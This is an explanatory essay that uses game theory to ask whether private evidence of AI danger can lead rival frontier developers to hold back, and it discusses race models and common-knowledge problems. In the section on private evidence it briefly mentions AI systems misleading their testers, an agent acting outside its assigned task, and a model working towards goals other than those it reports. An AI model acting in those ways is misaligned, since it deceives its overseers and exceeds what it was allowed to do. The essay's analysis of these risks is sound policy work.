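# Why private evidence of AI danger may not hold rival developers back

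## The decision two rival developers face

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems and compete for customers, investors and staff. Their researchers also look for misalignment, where a system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend. A developer that finds strong signs of misalignment can hold back its next, more capable system until it understands the problem. But if it does so alone, it may fall behind rivals whose systems may be just as dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when two such rivals will both hold back, and when both will continue even though each would prefer that neither did.

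At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in development if every other company and country paused too. "I think so," he said, but he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on minimum standards. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes the exchange at length.

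Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, appeared with Hassabis on a different panel that week. He said he wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected before AI matches people across the board. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) also reported. He said it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

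Only Hassabis endorsed a pause on condition that everyone joins. Retellings often say Amodei did too, but nobody asked him. Commentators also usually give Amodei the line "I would prefer that", which the transcript published by the World Economic Forum attributes to Hassabis. Speech-recognition software produced that transcript, so the transcript may be wrong. Amodei's doubt was about China. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work that out. Whether two companies could do so is less obvious than he made it sound.

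Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. Learning that its rival was also frightened would not help either company in such a game, and only an enforceable agreement could change the outcome. But Hassabis described a different preference, to stop if the others stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's, while further development raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm keeps developing regardless of its rival. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does, and the paper concludes that the problem is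 then one of coordination rather than competition.

### The payoffs

A much simpler example has the same high-risk structure. Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint (holding back the next, more capable system) and racing (developing it at full speed). Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each developer that races adds *p* to the chance of a catastrophe, in which each side loses 10, whoever caused it. A developer that races alone gains a lead worth 1, and its rival loses 4 in customers, investment and influence. If both race, neither gets ahead, so there is no such gain or loss.

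If both restrain, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gets 1 − 10*p* and the other gets −4 − 10*p*. If both race, together they add 2*p* to the danger, and each gets −20*p*. The table shows the payoffs when *p* is 20%, with A's first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −6 | −4, −4 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The unit is the value of a lead. A reader who finds 20% far too high, or a loss of 10 far too small for a catastrophe, can adjust both, because only their product affects the payoffs. If each racer adds 2% to the chance of a catastrophe and the loss is 100, the table is exactly the same.

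Suppose A expects B to restrain. If A races, it gains its lead of 1 but adds an expected loss of 2 from the extra danger, so it ends at −1, and restraint at 0 is better. Now suppose A expects B to race. If A races too, it again adds an expected loss of 2, but it escapes the loss of 4 from being left behind. It gets −4 by racing and −6 by restraint, so racing is better. A's best choice is therefore whatever it expects B to choose, and the same holds for B. (This depends on *p*: at low enough estimates the example does become a prisoner's dilemma.)

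A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The two that matter here are mutual restraint and mutual racing. In a third, each developer restrains with a probability of exactly two thirds, but the slightest shift in either developer's expectations moves play towards one of the other two.

Game theorists have two standard ways of comparing the equilibria, which give different answers for this table. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant because it is better for both sides: each gets 0, compared with −4 if both race. Racing is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two players and two choices means that it does better on average when a player thinks its rival is equally likely to do either thing. At even odds, restraint gives A an average of −3 (from 0 and −6), while racing gives it −2.5 (from −1 and −4). A developer with no idea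 what its rival will do should therefore race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

Suppose A believes that B will restrain with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is then −6(1 − *q*) from restraint and −*q* − 4(1 − *q*) from racing. The two are equal when *q* is two thirds. This is the required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is worth choosing. A loses 2 by restraining when B races, but only 1 by racing when B restrains, so it needs odds of at least two to one that B will restrain. Even a developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain should race, because it expects −2.2 from racing and −2.4 from restraint.

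The required confidence may be higher than two thirds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's technology determines the danger, so a second racer close behind adds none. Under that assumption, each side loses 2 instead of 4 when both race, and the other cells of the table stay the same. The required confidence then rises to four fifths, because joining a race already under way no longer makes anything worse. The example instead assumes that either developer's system could go wrong on its own, which seems more natural for misalignment and is also more favorable to restraint.

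A and B can't easily solve this by talking, because even a developer that intends to race does better if its rival restrains. In the bottom row of the table, it gets −1 if the rival restrains and −4 if the rival races. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do, and the rival has a reason to discount the promise. Nonzero made a simpler version of this point about Hassabis's answer in Davos, saying that such an answer is easy to give when no one expects the other players to agree. He may well have been sincere, but a rival deciding whether to stop could not learn much from his words alone.

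If B could watch A restrain before making its own choice, B would restrain too, since a payoff of 0 beats −1, and A could safely go first. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result in a richer model, where no equilibrium takes the technology past a definite threshold if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. The example covers the harder case, in which development is secret and neither side sees the other's choice in time to respond.

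### Who knows what

Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so evidence of danger affects a developer in two ways. It changes the developer's own estimate of *p*, and it changes what the developer can expect from a rival who may or may not have similar evidence. An older story about hunters helps separate these two effects.

In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, each hunter chooses between rabbits, which one person can catch alone, and a stag, which takes a group. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (Liddell and DeDeo, 2015) describes a failed stag hunt as a serious setback, and notes that hunters who all prefer the stag can still end up chasing rabbits because each is unsure whether the others know that he or she is willing to hunt it.

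Imagine two hunters, Anna and Ben, who live at opposite ends of a wood and cannot talk before they set out. Neither will hunt a stag unless there are signs of one. Anna finds fresh tracks. Her evidence is private because she cannot assume that Ben has seen it, believed it or acted on it. Later, Ben walks past the same tracks alone. The stag is now mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others know it.

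Although both hunters are sure about the stag, Anna is no better placed than before. She does not know that Ben came by, and she imagines him going after rabbits. Even if someone tells her that he did come by, she may still wonder whether Ben knows that she saw the tracks too. If he thinks she missed them, he will expect her to go after rabbits and will do the same. Doubt about what the other party knows, or about what they think you know, is called higher-order doubt.

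Had the two of them come upon the tracks together, each watching the other look, this would not have arisen. The stag would have been common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private messages are a poor substitute. Liddell and DeDeo take a hunt that needs three people and follow one member who carries assurances back and forth between the other two. Each assurance creates a new fact that someone has yet to hear about, so in principle the errand never finishes. The members could instead gather and declare their willingness face to face, in public. (Real people, they add, make do with rules of thumb well short of the infinite ideal.)

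### Why a rival may not see the evidence

For an AI developer, private evidence of danger could include a test log showing a system misleading its testers, a record of an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) acting outside its assigned task, or signs from inside the model that it is working towards something other than what it reports. Amodei said in Davos that Anthropic had "increasingly documented the bad behaviours of the models when they emerge", and that it was trying to address them through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

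Much of this evidence can come from systems the developer has not released, and sits in its own records. The developer may have ordinary reasons to keep it private. Publishing logs can reveal how it trains its systems, show attackers their weaknesses, or embarrass it in front of customers. If it publishes a summary, a rival cannot easily tell what it left out, or whether it exaggerated the danger in the hope that others will slow down.

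Proposals from the developers themselves suggest that outsiders do not see enough at present. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. Hassabis said the direction was correct. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* summarised his own proposal from July, for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if major risks came to light. That would help with a model close to release, but would do less about what a developer finds during the months of training and internal use before then. It is also unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let the companies coordinate their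 pace among themselves.

### The puzzle

Suppose A and B have each found evidence of this kind in their own systems and privately concluded that racing adds 20% to the chance of catastrophe. Both face the payoffs in the table above and would like mutual restraint best, but they might still race.

A cannot see B's evidence and guesses there is a 60% chance that B has found comparable evidence of danger. A assumes that if B has found nothing, it will see little danger and race. So even if A were certain that a worried B would hold back, it could be at most 60% confident that B will do so. A needs to be two-thirds confident to hold back itself, so it races. B reasons the same way and races too, and each takes the other's racing as a sign that the other was never worried.

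Now suppose A learns through a leak that B holds the same 20% estimate. B does not know about the leak and may still be wondering whether A has found anything. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will race for that reason, its confidence that B will hold back is again 60%. A still races because of what B may believe about A, even though A is now sure of the danger and sure that B sees it too.

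## Checking whether mutual restraint is possible at all

In the puzzle, A and B raced because each doubted what the other knew. Removing those doubts helps only if both would then hold back. At an estimate of 20% they could, but at 5% they would race even if each had read all of the other's test logs. So anyone judging a piece of evidence has to check first whether the payoffs allow restraint when both sides know everything, and then ask who knows what.

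### Three bands of danger

In the example, racing lowers a developer's payoff by 10*p* whatever its rival does. It also raises that payoff by 1 if the rival holds back, because the developer gains the lead, and by 4 if the rival races, because the developer avoids a loss. The better choice therefore depends on how 10*p* compares with 1 and 4.

When *p* is below 10%, the expected loss from racing is less than 1, so racing is the better choice against either kind of rival. Both developers therefore race and end up worse off than if neither had raced (at 5%, each gets −1 instead of 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and sharing evidence helps only if it persuades the developers that *p* is higher than they thought.

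When *p* is between 10% and 40%, the expected harm from racing is greater than the value of the lead but smaller than the loss from falling behind. The game is then a stag hunt, as it was at 20%, and mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

Above 40%, restraint is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. At 45%, a developer whose rival races gets −8.5 from restraint and −9 from racing, so it would rather fall behind than add to the danger. A developer with evidence this strong would hold back even if its rival never saw the evidence.

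Most of the difficulty lies in the middle band, and it isn't the same all the way across. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*. Racing then brings A an average gain of 4 − 3*q* (1 if B restrains, 4 if B races) and costs 10*p*. The two are equal at A's required confidence:

*q* = (4 − 10*p*) / 3

| Danger added by each racer (*p*) | Required confidence | Better choice at even odds |
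|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Racing |
| 15% | 83% | Racing |
| 20% | 67% | Racing |
| 25% | 50% | Neither |
| 30% | 33% | Restraint |
| 40% | 0% | Restraint |

When the danger is 10%, restraint makes sense only for a developer that is certain its rival will also hold back. Each extra percentage point of danger lowers the required confidence by a little over three points. At 25%, restraint becomes risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Between 10% and 25%, mutual restraint is possible and both sides want it, but racing is risk-dominant. Developers with only private evidence tend to make the risk-dominant choice because small doubts about each other's evidence compound, so making evidence public could matter most in this range.

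### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Most published versions of this game are about states, usually the United States and China, developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, makes the same case with a small model whose threshold is easy to calculate.

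In that model, neither side gains or loses if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone wins with probability 1 − *p*, but with probability *p* it loses control of its system and everyone suffers a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and losing is as bad as winning is good. If the catastrophe is *d* times as bad as winning is good, building alone beats a mutual pause only while 1 − *p* is greater than *dp*, so the prisoner's dilemma ends at *p* = 1/(1 + *d*). This threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal.

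The essay replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". With these payoffs, he would be right only if human extinction were at most as bad as winning would be good.

But the threshold marks only where an agreement starts to be possible. By the same calculation, the essay's payoffs imply that each side must be (1 − *p*)/(*dp*) confident that the other will hold back, which is 100% at the threshold. If a side puts even odds on the other holding back, and a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes the better choice only when the danger reaches about 18%. If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, the figure is about 2%. As a rule of thumb, the danger has to be nearly twice the essay's threshold before a side with no idea what the other will do should pause. The essay acknowledges this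 gap and calls verification and assurance the hard part.

The essay correctly notes that how bad it is to lose doesn't change the threshold. The same is true for A and B, because a developer whose rival has stopped won't fall behind by stopping too. But a developer that fears losing more needs more confidence that its rival will stop before it stops itself. If A's loss from falling behind were 5 instead of 4, the prisoner's dilemma would still end at 10%, but the confidence A needs at an estimate of 20% would rise from 67% to 75%.

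The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Prisoner's dilemma ends at | Restraint is risk-dominant from | Restraint is best regardless from | Required confidence at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| Lead worth 3, not 1 | 30% | 35% | 40% | None is enough |
| Falling behind costs 5, not 4 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Catastrophe costs 100, not 10 | 1% | 2.5% | 4% | 0% |
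| Second racer adds no danger | 10% | 50% | Never | 80% |

The last row matters a great deal, and published models often just assume an answer to it. In the essay, whichever superintelligence comes first defeats or prevents any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Racing against a rival who is also racing then adds no danger, and the top band, where restraint is best whatever the rival does, shrinks to the case where doom is certain. In the comments, the essay's author agrees that the band would reappear if a loser's misaligned system could also cause a catastrophe, as the example of A and B assumes.

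*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. Being first is worth *A* and being second *B*, and a country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. The gain from accelerating, before subtracting *c*, is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is the prisoner's dilemma of the title only if this gain exceeds *c*. If the gain is less than *c*, it is a coordination game.

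A large prize matters here only to the extent that racing improves the chance of winning it. Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and accelerating raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points. The gain from accelerating is 2, so a shared cost of 4 is enough for a coordination game. The required confidence is the gain divided by the shared cost, here one half. Abraham and colleagues say that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

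In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs assumed by the view they oppose. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone racer still gets 4. They then argue that winning may bring less power than people expect, and cut the lone racer's payoff to 3.

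Racing now only ties with restraint when the rival restrains, and it is still better when the rival races. A side would have to be completely certain that its rival will restrain before holding back, exactly as A does at 10%. The paper's payoffs are meant to be read for their order, not their size, so this is more a limit on what the table can prove than an error in it. Making the mutual race look worse isn't enough unless a developer that races alone is also worse off, and much of the paper's evidence about danger would apply to a lone racer too.

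### Four strategic worlds

The games so far treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), lets one state be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk if it wins. Pausing here means going slowly enough to be safe, so a pausing state may still win. A safe win is worth 1, and the preprint examines how large the cost of catastrophe, *C*, must be for pausing to make sense.

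When the cost is low, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. When the cost is higher, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the states face a problem of Trust. In Safe Harmony, both states prefer to pause. In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a case that the example of A and B does not include.

Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives thresholds for these worlds. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, where even a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, Trust starts when the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and Safe Harmony starts at about 8.9 times. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives less of an advantage. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

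A threshold of 1.6 looks much more favourable to restraint than the essay's model, which requires a catastrophe 5.7 times as bad as winning is good when the danger is 15%. Most of the difference comes from how the two models score a mutual pause. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a mutual pause gives each state an even chance of a safe win, which is worth half a point, whereas the essay scores it as zero. On the essay's scale, the 1.6 becomes about 4.2. The rest of the gap exists because a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' game can still win.

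Now suppose the leader would win 88% of contests in which both sides made the same choice. When the catastrophe is roughly 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does better to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard does better to race even if the leader pauses. The laggard has little to lose by racing and a small chance of overtaking. Sharing evidence of danger wouldn't produce mutual restraint here, and neither would better verification, since the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader had stopped.

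### The case that restraint will not hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the opposing view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which has reportedly been influential in US policy circles. He expects severe safety problems once AI systems speed up AI research, and thinks the leader may need to delay by about six months to deal with them. But he also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, perhaps even against an enemy's nuclear weapons. He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what they could gain from it. Any arms-control agreement would then be "extremely unstable", because one party could too easily break out of it and race ahead. He hopes instead that democratic countries will have a long enough lead to use some of it for safety.

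For A and B, this amounts to claiming that the lead is worth far more than 1. Two racers can't add more than 100% to the chance of catastrophe between them, so *p* can't exceed 50%. If a lead were worth 5 or more, half the loss from a catastrophe, racing against a restrained rival would be worthwhile at every possible estimate of *p*. Someone who believes this can accept all the evidence of misalignment and still race. Arguing about the value of the lead would be more likely to persuade them than publishing another test log.

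Aschenbrenner says breakout is tempting because countries have an incentive to race ahead and fear that others will. Proof that a rival has stopped could be enough to restrain a country that would race only out of fear, but only penalties can restrain one that would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

The ease of breakout also makes mutual restraint less attractive. The example values mutual restraint at 0, as if it would last. If each side instead expects a fair chance that the other will break out later, it might value mutual restraint at −2. Racing alone, at 1 − 10*p*, is then worse than mutual restraint only when *p* exceeds 30%, so an estimate of 20%, which left room for restraint before, no longer does. This seems to be the strongest form of Aschenbrenner's argument, because it works even if the prize is modest. The boundary therefore also depends partly on how well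 each side could detect a breakout. Firms that can watch and respond to each other over time, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), face a different game.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model that compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, waiting keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a first strike must promise before it is worth the risk. In the paper's AGI race, a player that waits does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the threshold for deploying a system. For A, this would mean that its own racing added nothing to *p*, leaving only the gains of 1 and 4, so it would race. The result depends on the rival going ahead, with the same chance of disaster, if A waits. If the rival would also have waited,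 A's choice does change the danger. The result is therefore a good guide to dealing with a rival that can't be stopped, but a poor reason to think A's rival is one.

The prize may also be smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance may require being many steps ahead, and that such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the survival of nuclear deterrence as one reason for doubt, because an attempt to disable an arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of their considerations is conclusive, and they take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so.

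### Estimating the payoffs

No balance sheet contains these quantities, but two questions to a developer's leadership would give a rough idea of them. How much extra chance of catastrophe would it accept to gain a lead over a rival that had definitely stopped? And how much would it accept to avoid falling behind a rival that had not? For A the answers are 10% and 40%, the two edges of the middle band. The required confidence is the distance from the current estimate up to the second answer, divided by the distance between the two answers. At 20% that is 20 points out of 30, or two thirds. (If the second answer is lower than the first, the developer would race in between only when its rival had stopped, and the game is no longer a stag hunt.)

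Leaders may not answer candidly, so a reader also needs outside evidence. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four are payoffs: gaining a lot from mutual cooperation, losing little if others don't reciprocate, gaining little by exploiting others, and losing a lot if nobody cooperates. The fifth is trust, which corresponds to *q*. They also warn against assuming that being first brings a large advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from a better-understood market, and some studies find that they often do better.

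A company beaten by a competitor loses customers and staff, which is far less serious than military subjugation, so the prize for winning should be smaller than in the models about states. But a company that cares only about profit counts only its own losses, and the most it can lose in a catastrophe is its entire future. If a lead would add a tenth to the company's value, it is about right to set the loss from a catastrophe at 10 and the gain from a lead at 1. If a lead would add half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at any estimate of danger. Askell and colleagues doubt that companies care only about profit, and they treat that assumption as close to a worst case.

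The most common mistake about *p* is to use the total chance that AI ends badly instead of the difference one developer's racing makes to that chance. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about one developer's racing. The August essay similarly cites Amodei and Elon Musk, who have each given probabilities of 10% or more, as evidence that an agreement is possible by their own estimates. Either man could believe that the total chance of catastrophe is 15% and that his own company's racing adds one percentage point to it, or even reduces it by keeping someone less careful out of the lead.

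Present earnings can mislead in another way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Judged by a single round, both players prefer a race to a pause, so they have nothing to negotiate (game theorists call this deadlock). But unsafe choices also build up a risk that takes effect at the end, and once that risk can exceed about 13%, the players do better in total if both stay safe. A company judging by this quarter's revenue may be overlooking later risk in the same way. Still, the revenue is a real gain. If two racing developers each earned an extra 1 from new products, they would prefer a race to mutual restraint whenever *p* was below 5%.

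A developer that expects its rival to race will refuse to stop alone in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so its refusal is very weak evidence of which game it is in. Its response to a rival that had definitely stopped would be far stronger evidence. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause fits a stag hunt. A developer that speeds up after confirming a rival's pause is probably in the prisoner's dilemma band, or is the laggard in a game of subversion.

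The two developers may also disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both assume that they agree, and both name this as a limitation. Suppose A puts *p* at 20%, while B looks at the same logs, blames a quirk of the tests, and puts it at 5%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows that, A should race too, because at 20% it would rather race than fall behind. Mutual restraint is then impossible, even though A's evidence is strong and both sides have seen it. A therefore needs to know B's estimate as well as its own to tell whether restraint is possible.

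## Tracing what each developer knows about what the other knows

Suppose the payoffs pass that check. A and B agree on what a given test result would mean, and at a danger of 20% each would hold back if it were at least two-thirds confident that the other would too. A then finds a result that puts the danger at 20% and sends it to B. B may not receive it. If B does receive it, A may not know that, and if A finds out, B may not know that A has. Any of these gaps could be enough to make both race, so the next check is to follow the finding from one developer to the other and back, working out what each can infer at every step.

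### The two generals

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses described the problem through a story about an army. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells it with small changes. Two divisions camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. The eastern general learns that the enemy is unprepared. If both divisions attack at dawn, they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost or captured.

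The eastern general sends a messenger with the instruction to attack. Until he hears back, he can't be sure that the western general received it, so he won't attack. The western general sends a confirmation, but he knows that the eastern general won't attack without it, so he waits until he is sure that it arrived. The eastern general sends word that it did, but now he can't be sure that this message arrived. However many messengers get through, one of the generals always has a reason to wait. If every message might fail, no arrangement of messages lets the generals sometimes attack together while guaranteeing that neither ever attacks alone.

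Few generals would insist on that guarantee. Suppose messengers rarely fail and both generals follow orders they received in advance. The eastern general attacks whenever he knows the enemy is unprepared, and the western general attacks whenever the first message reaches him. They nearly always win, and the eastern division only occasionally attacks alone. Morris and Shin show that these are the best possible orders when messengers are reliable enough.

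But the difficulty returns if each general decides for himself, after the messengers stop arriving, whether attacking is worth the risk to his own division. A and B are in that position, since nobody gives them orders.

### The email game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the story into a game between two self-interested players whose computers exchange emails. Applied to developers A and B, the game starts with a 30% chance that danger is high, meaning that each developer that races adds 20% to the chance of catastrophe. Otherwise danger is low, and each developer that races adds 2%. Only A can tell from its tests whether danger is high or low.

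If danger is high, A's computer automatically sends B's a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 5% chance of being lost. If danger is low, A's computer sends nothing. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, then chooses between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice.

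When danger is low, A races whatever it expects B to do, because a 2% danger is well within the range where the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning then goes one message at a time.

**B hears nothing.** Either danger is low, which initially had a 70% chance, or danger is high and A's message failed, which had a 1.5% chance (30% × 5%). B therefore thinks the chance of high danger is about 2%. B races because doing so gains it 3.8 if danger is low, when A is racing too, and loses it at most 1 if danger is high.

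**A knows that danger is high but gets no confirmation.** Either A's message failed (5%), or it arrived and B's confirmation failed (95% × 5% = 4.75%). The chance that A's message failed is therefore 5/9.75, or about 51%, and in that case B has heard nothing and is racing. So A can be at most 49% confident that B is holding back, even if B would certainly hold back after hearing from A. A needs to be 67% confident to hold back, so it races.

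**B has A's message but hears nothing after confirming it.** B knows that danger is high, but it can't tell whether its confirmation failed, in which case A is racing for the reason just given, or the confirmation arrived and A's next message failed. The odds are again 51 to 49 that the confirmation failed, so B races.

**A has only one confirmation.** A knows that danger is high and that B knows it too. But A races because there is a 51% chance that its latest message failed, in which case B would be racing.

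The same reasoning applies at every later step. A developer whose last message has gone unanswered always thinks it slightly more likely that the message failed than that the answer did, and the previous step shows that a rival who missed the message will race. So both developers race however many messages arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the same argument with different payoffs, though its players also need two-thirds confidence.

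When danger is high, 19 messages arrive on average before one fails, and at least ten arrive about 60% of the time. After ten messages, both developers know that danger is high, both know that both know, and so on for several more levels. They still race and get −4 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

Making the messages more reliable doesn't solve this. Even if only 1% failed, a developer that received no answer would still think there was a 50.3% chance that its last message hadn't arrived. Missing answers would be rarer, but a lost message and a lost reply would still be almost equally likely explanations.

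Starting out nearly sure of the danger may not help either. Suppose A and B both began 98% sure that danger was high. If B heard nothing, it would think there was a 29% chance that danger was low, which is enough to make it race, and the rest of the argument would follow. If they began 99% sure, B could safely hold back even after hearing nothing, as long as it expected A to hold back whenever danger was high. But if the failure rate then fell from 5% to 1%, B would take silence as stronger evidence that A had nothing to report, so it would race, and so would A.

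Mutual restraint might even be easier if A had no test. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a pair of examples in which people who have only a shared starting estimate can be jointly confident of something, and lose that joint confidence when each gets some private information. Suppose again that A and B both start out 98% sure that danger is high. Without a test, each would estimate the danger at 19.6% and know that the other did too, so mutual restraint would be possible. If A gets a perfect test and the computers start exchanging messages, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. This result depends on a high shared starting estimate, which real developers may not have, but it is a reason not to assume that more internal testing always makes restraint easier.

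### Where the argument stops working

If the high danger is 30% instead of 20%, the required confidence falls to one third. If A gets no confirmation, it still thinks there is a 49% chance that B received its message. That is now enough for A to hold back without waiting for an answer, provided it expects B to hold back after hearing from it. When B receives the message, it knows that danger is high and expects A to be holding back already, so it holds back too. When danger is high, both hold back 95% of the time, and the later confirmations make no difference.

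The developers might still race at 30%, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each expects the other to race no matter what messages arrive, each should race too. Higher-order doubt rules out mutual restraint at 20%, but at 30% both mutual restraint and mutual racing remain possible.

With a 5% failure rate, restraint becomes possible at a danger of about 25.4%. As messages become more reliable, this threshold falls towards 25%, the level at which restraint becomes risk-dominant. At a danger of 20%, the payoffs alone already made racing risk-dominant. Higher-order doubt ruled out mutual restraint, which both developers preferred.

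The same kind of doubt can also rule out racing. The chain of reasoning has to start from a situation in which one choice is best whatever the rival does, which in the email game is low danger. Suppose instead that the usual danger is 45%, where restraint is best regardless, and that A's computer sends a message only when A's tests show that the danger is 30%. If B hears nothing, it holds back. If A gets no confirmation, it thinks there is a 51% chance that B heard nothing and is holding back. A prefers to hold back if that chance is above 33%, so it does. The argument repeats at every later step, so both hold back however many messages arrive. If the 30% danger were common knowledge, mutual racing would also be an equilibrium.

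Morris and Shin also describe a guarantee that Atsushi Kajii and Morris proved for choices requiring less than 50% confidence. Suppose that on nine occasions out of ten, both developers know the danger is 30%. Whatever system they use to exchange messages, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back on at least 80% of occasions. The guarantee weakens quickly as the required confidence rises towards 50%. At a danger of 26.5%, the required confidence is 45% and the guarantee covers only 45% of occasions. At a danger of 25% or below, it covers none.

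None of this depends on emails. Morris and Shin note that the same problem arises when each side has its own noisy evidence.

### How a warning gets lost in a laboratory

Real developers don't have computers that endlessly confirm each other's messages. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, points out that Rubinstein meant the game to show that many levels of knowing what the other knows are very different from common knowledge, not to model how people communicate. Applying the game to A and B requires deciding what counts as a message arriving. Here, A's warning arrives only if it leads the people who decide B's pace to see the danger as A does. It could fail to do this in several ways even if B receives the email.

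Legal caution is one reason B may not learn what A knows. B's lawyers may worry that discussing the pace of development with a competitor looks like collusion, and tell staff not to read or answer A's message. A's lawyers may also have reduced a detailed log to a vague paragraph, leaving out details that A knows and B doesn't.

The finding may also be ambiguous. A system that seems, from a log, to be misleading its testers might only have misunderstood its instructions. A has watched the system for months and may find the worrying explanation obvious, but B has seen only the log.

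Or a safety researcher at B could read the warning, take it seriously, and fail to get it to the executive who approves the next training run. In de Jaegher's version of the game, players receive a message only if they are attentive when it arrives, and being attentive lowers their payoff. An executive who gets hundreds of messages a day has even less attention to spare than these players.

Finally, B may not believe the warning, because it suspects A of exaggerating.

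Nobody knows how often each of these failures would happen, but 5% looks optimistic. If each of the four stopped one warning in ten, only about 66% of warnings would get through. That is slightly less than the 67% confidence A needs when the danger is 20%, so A would race even if it had no reason to wait for an answer.

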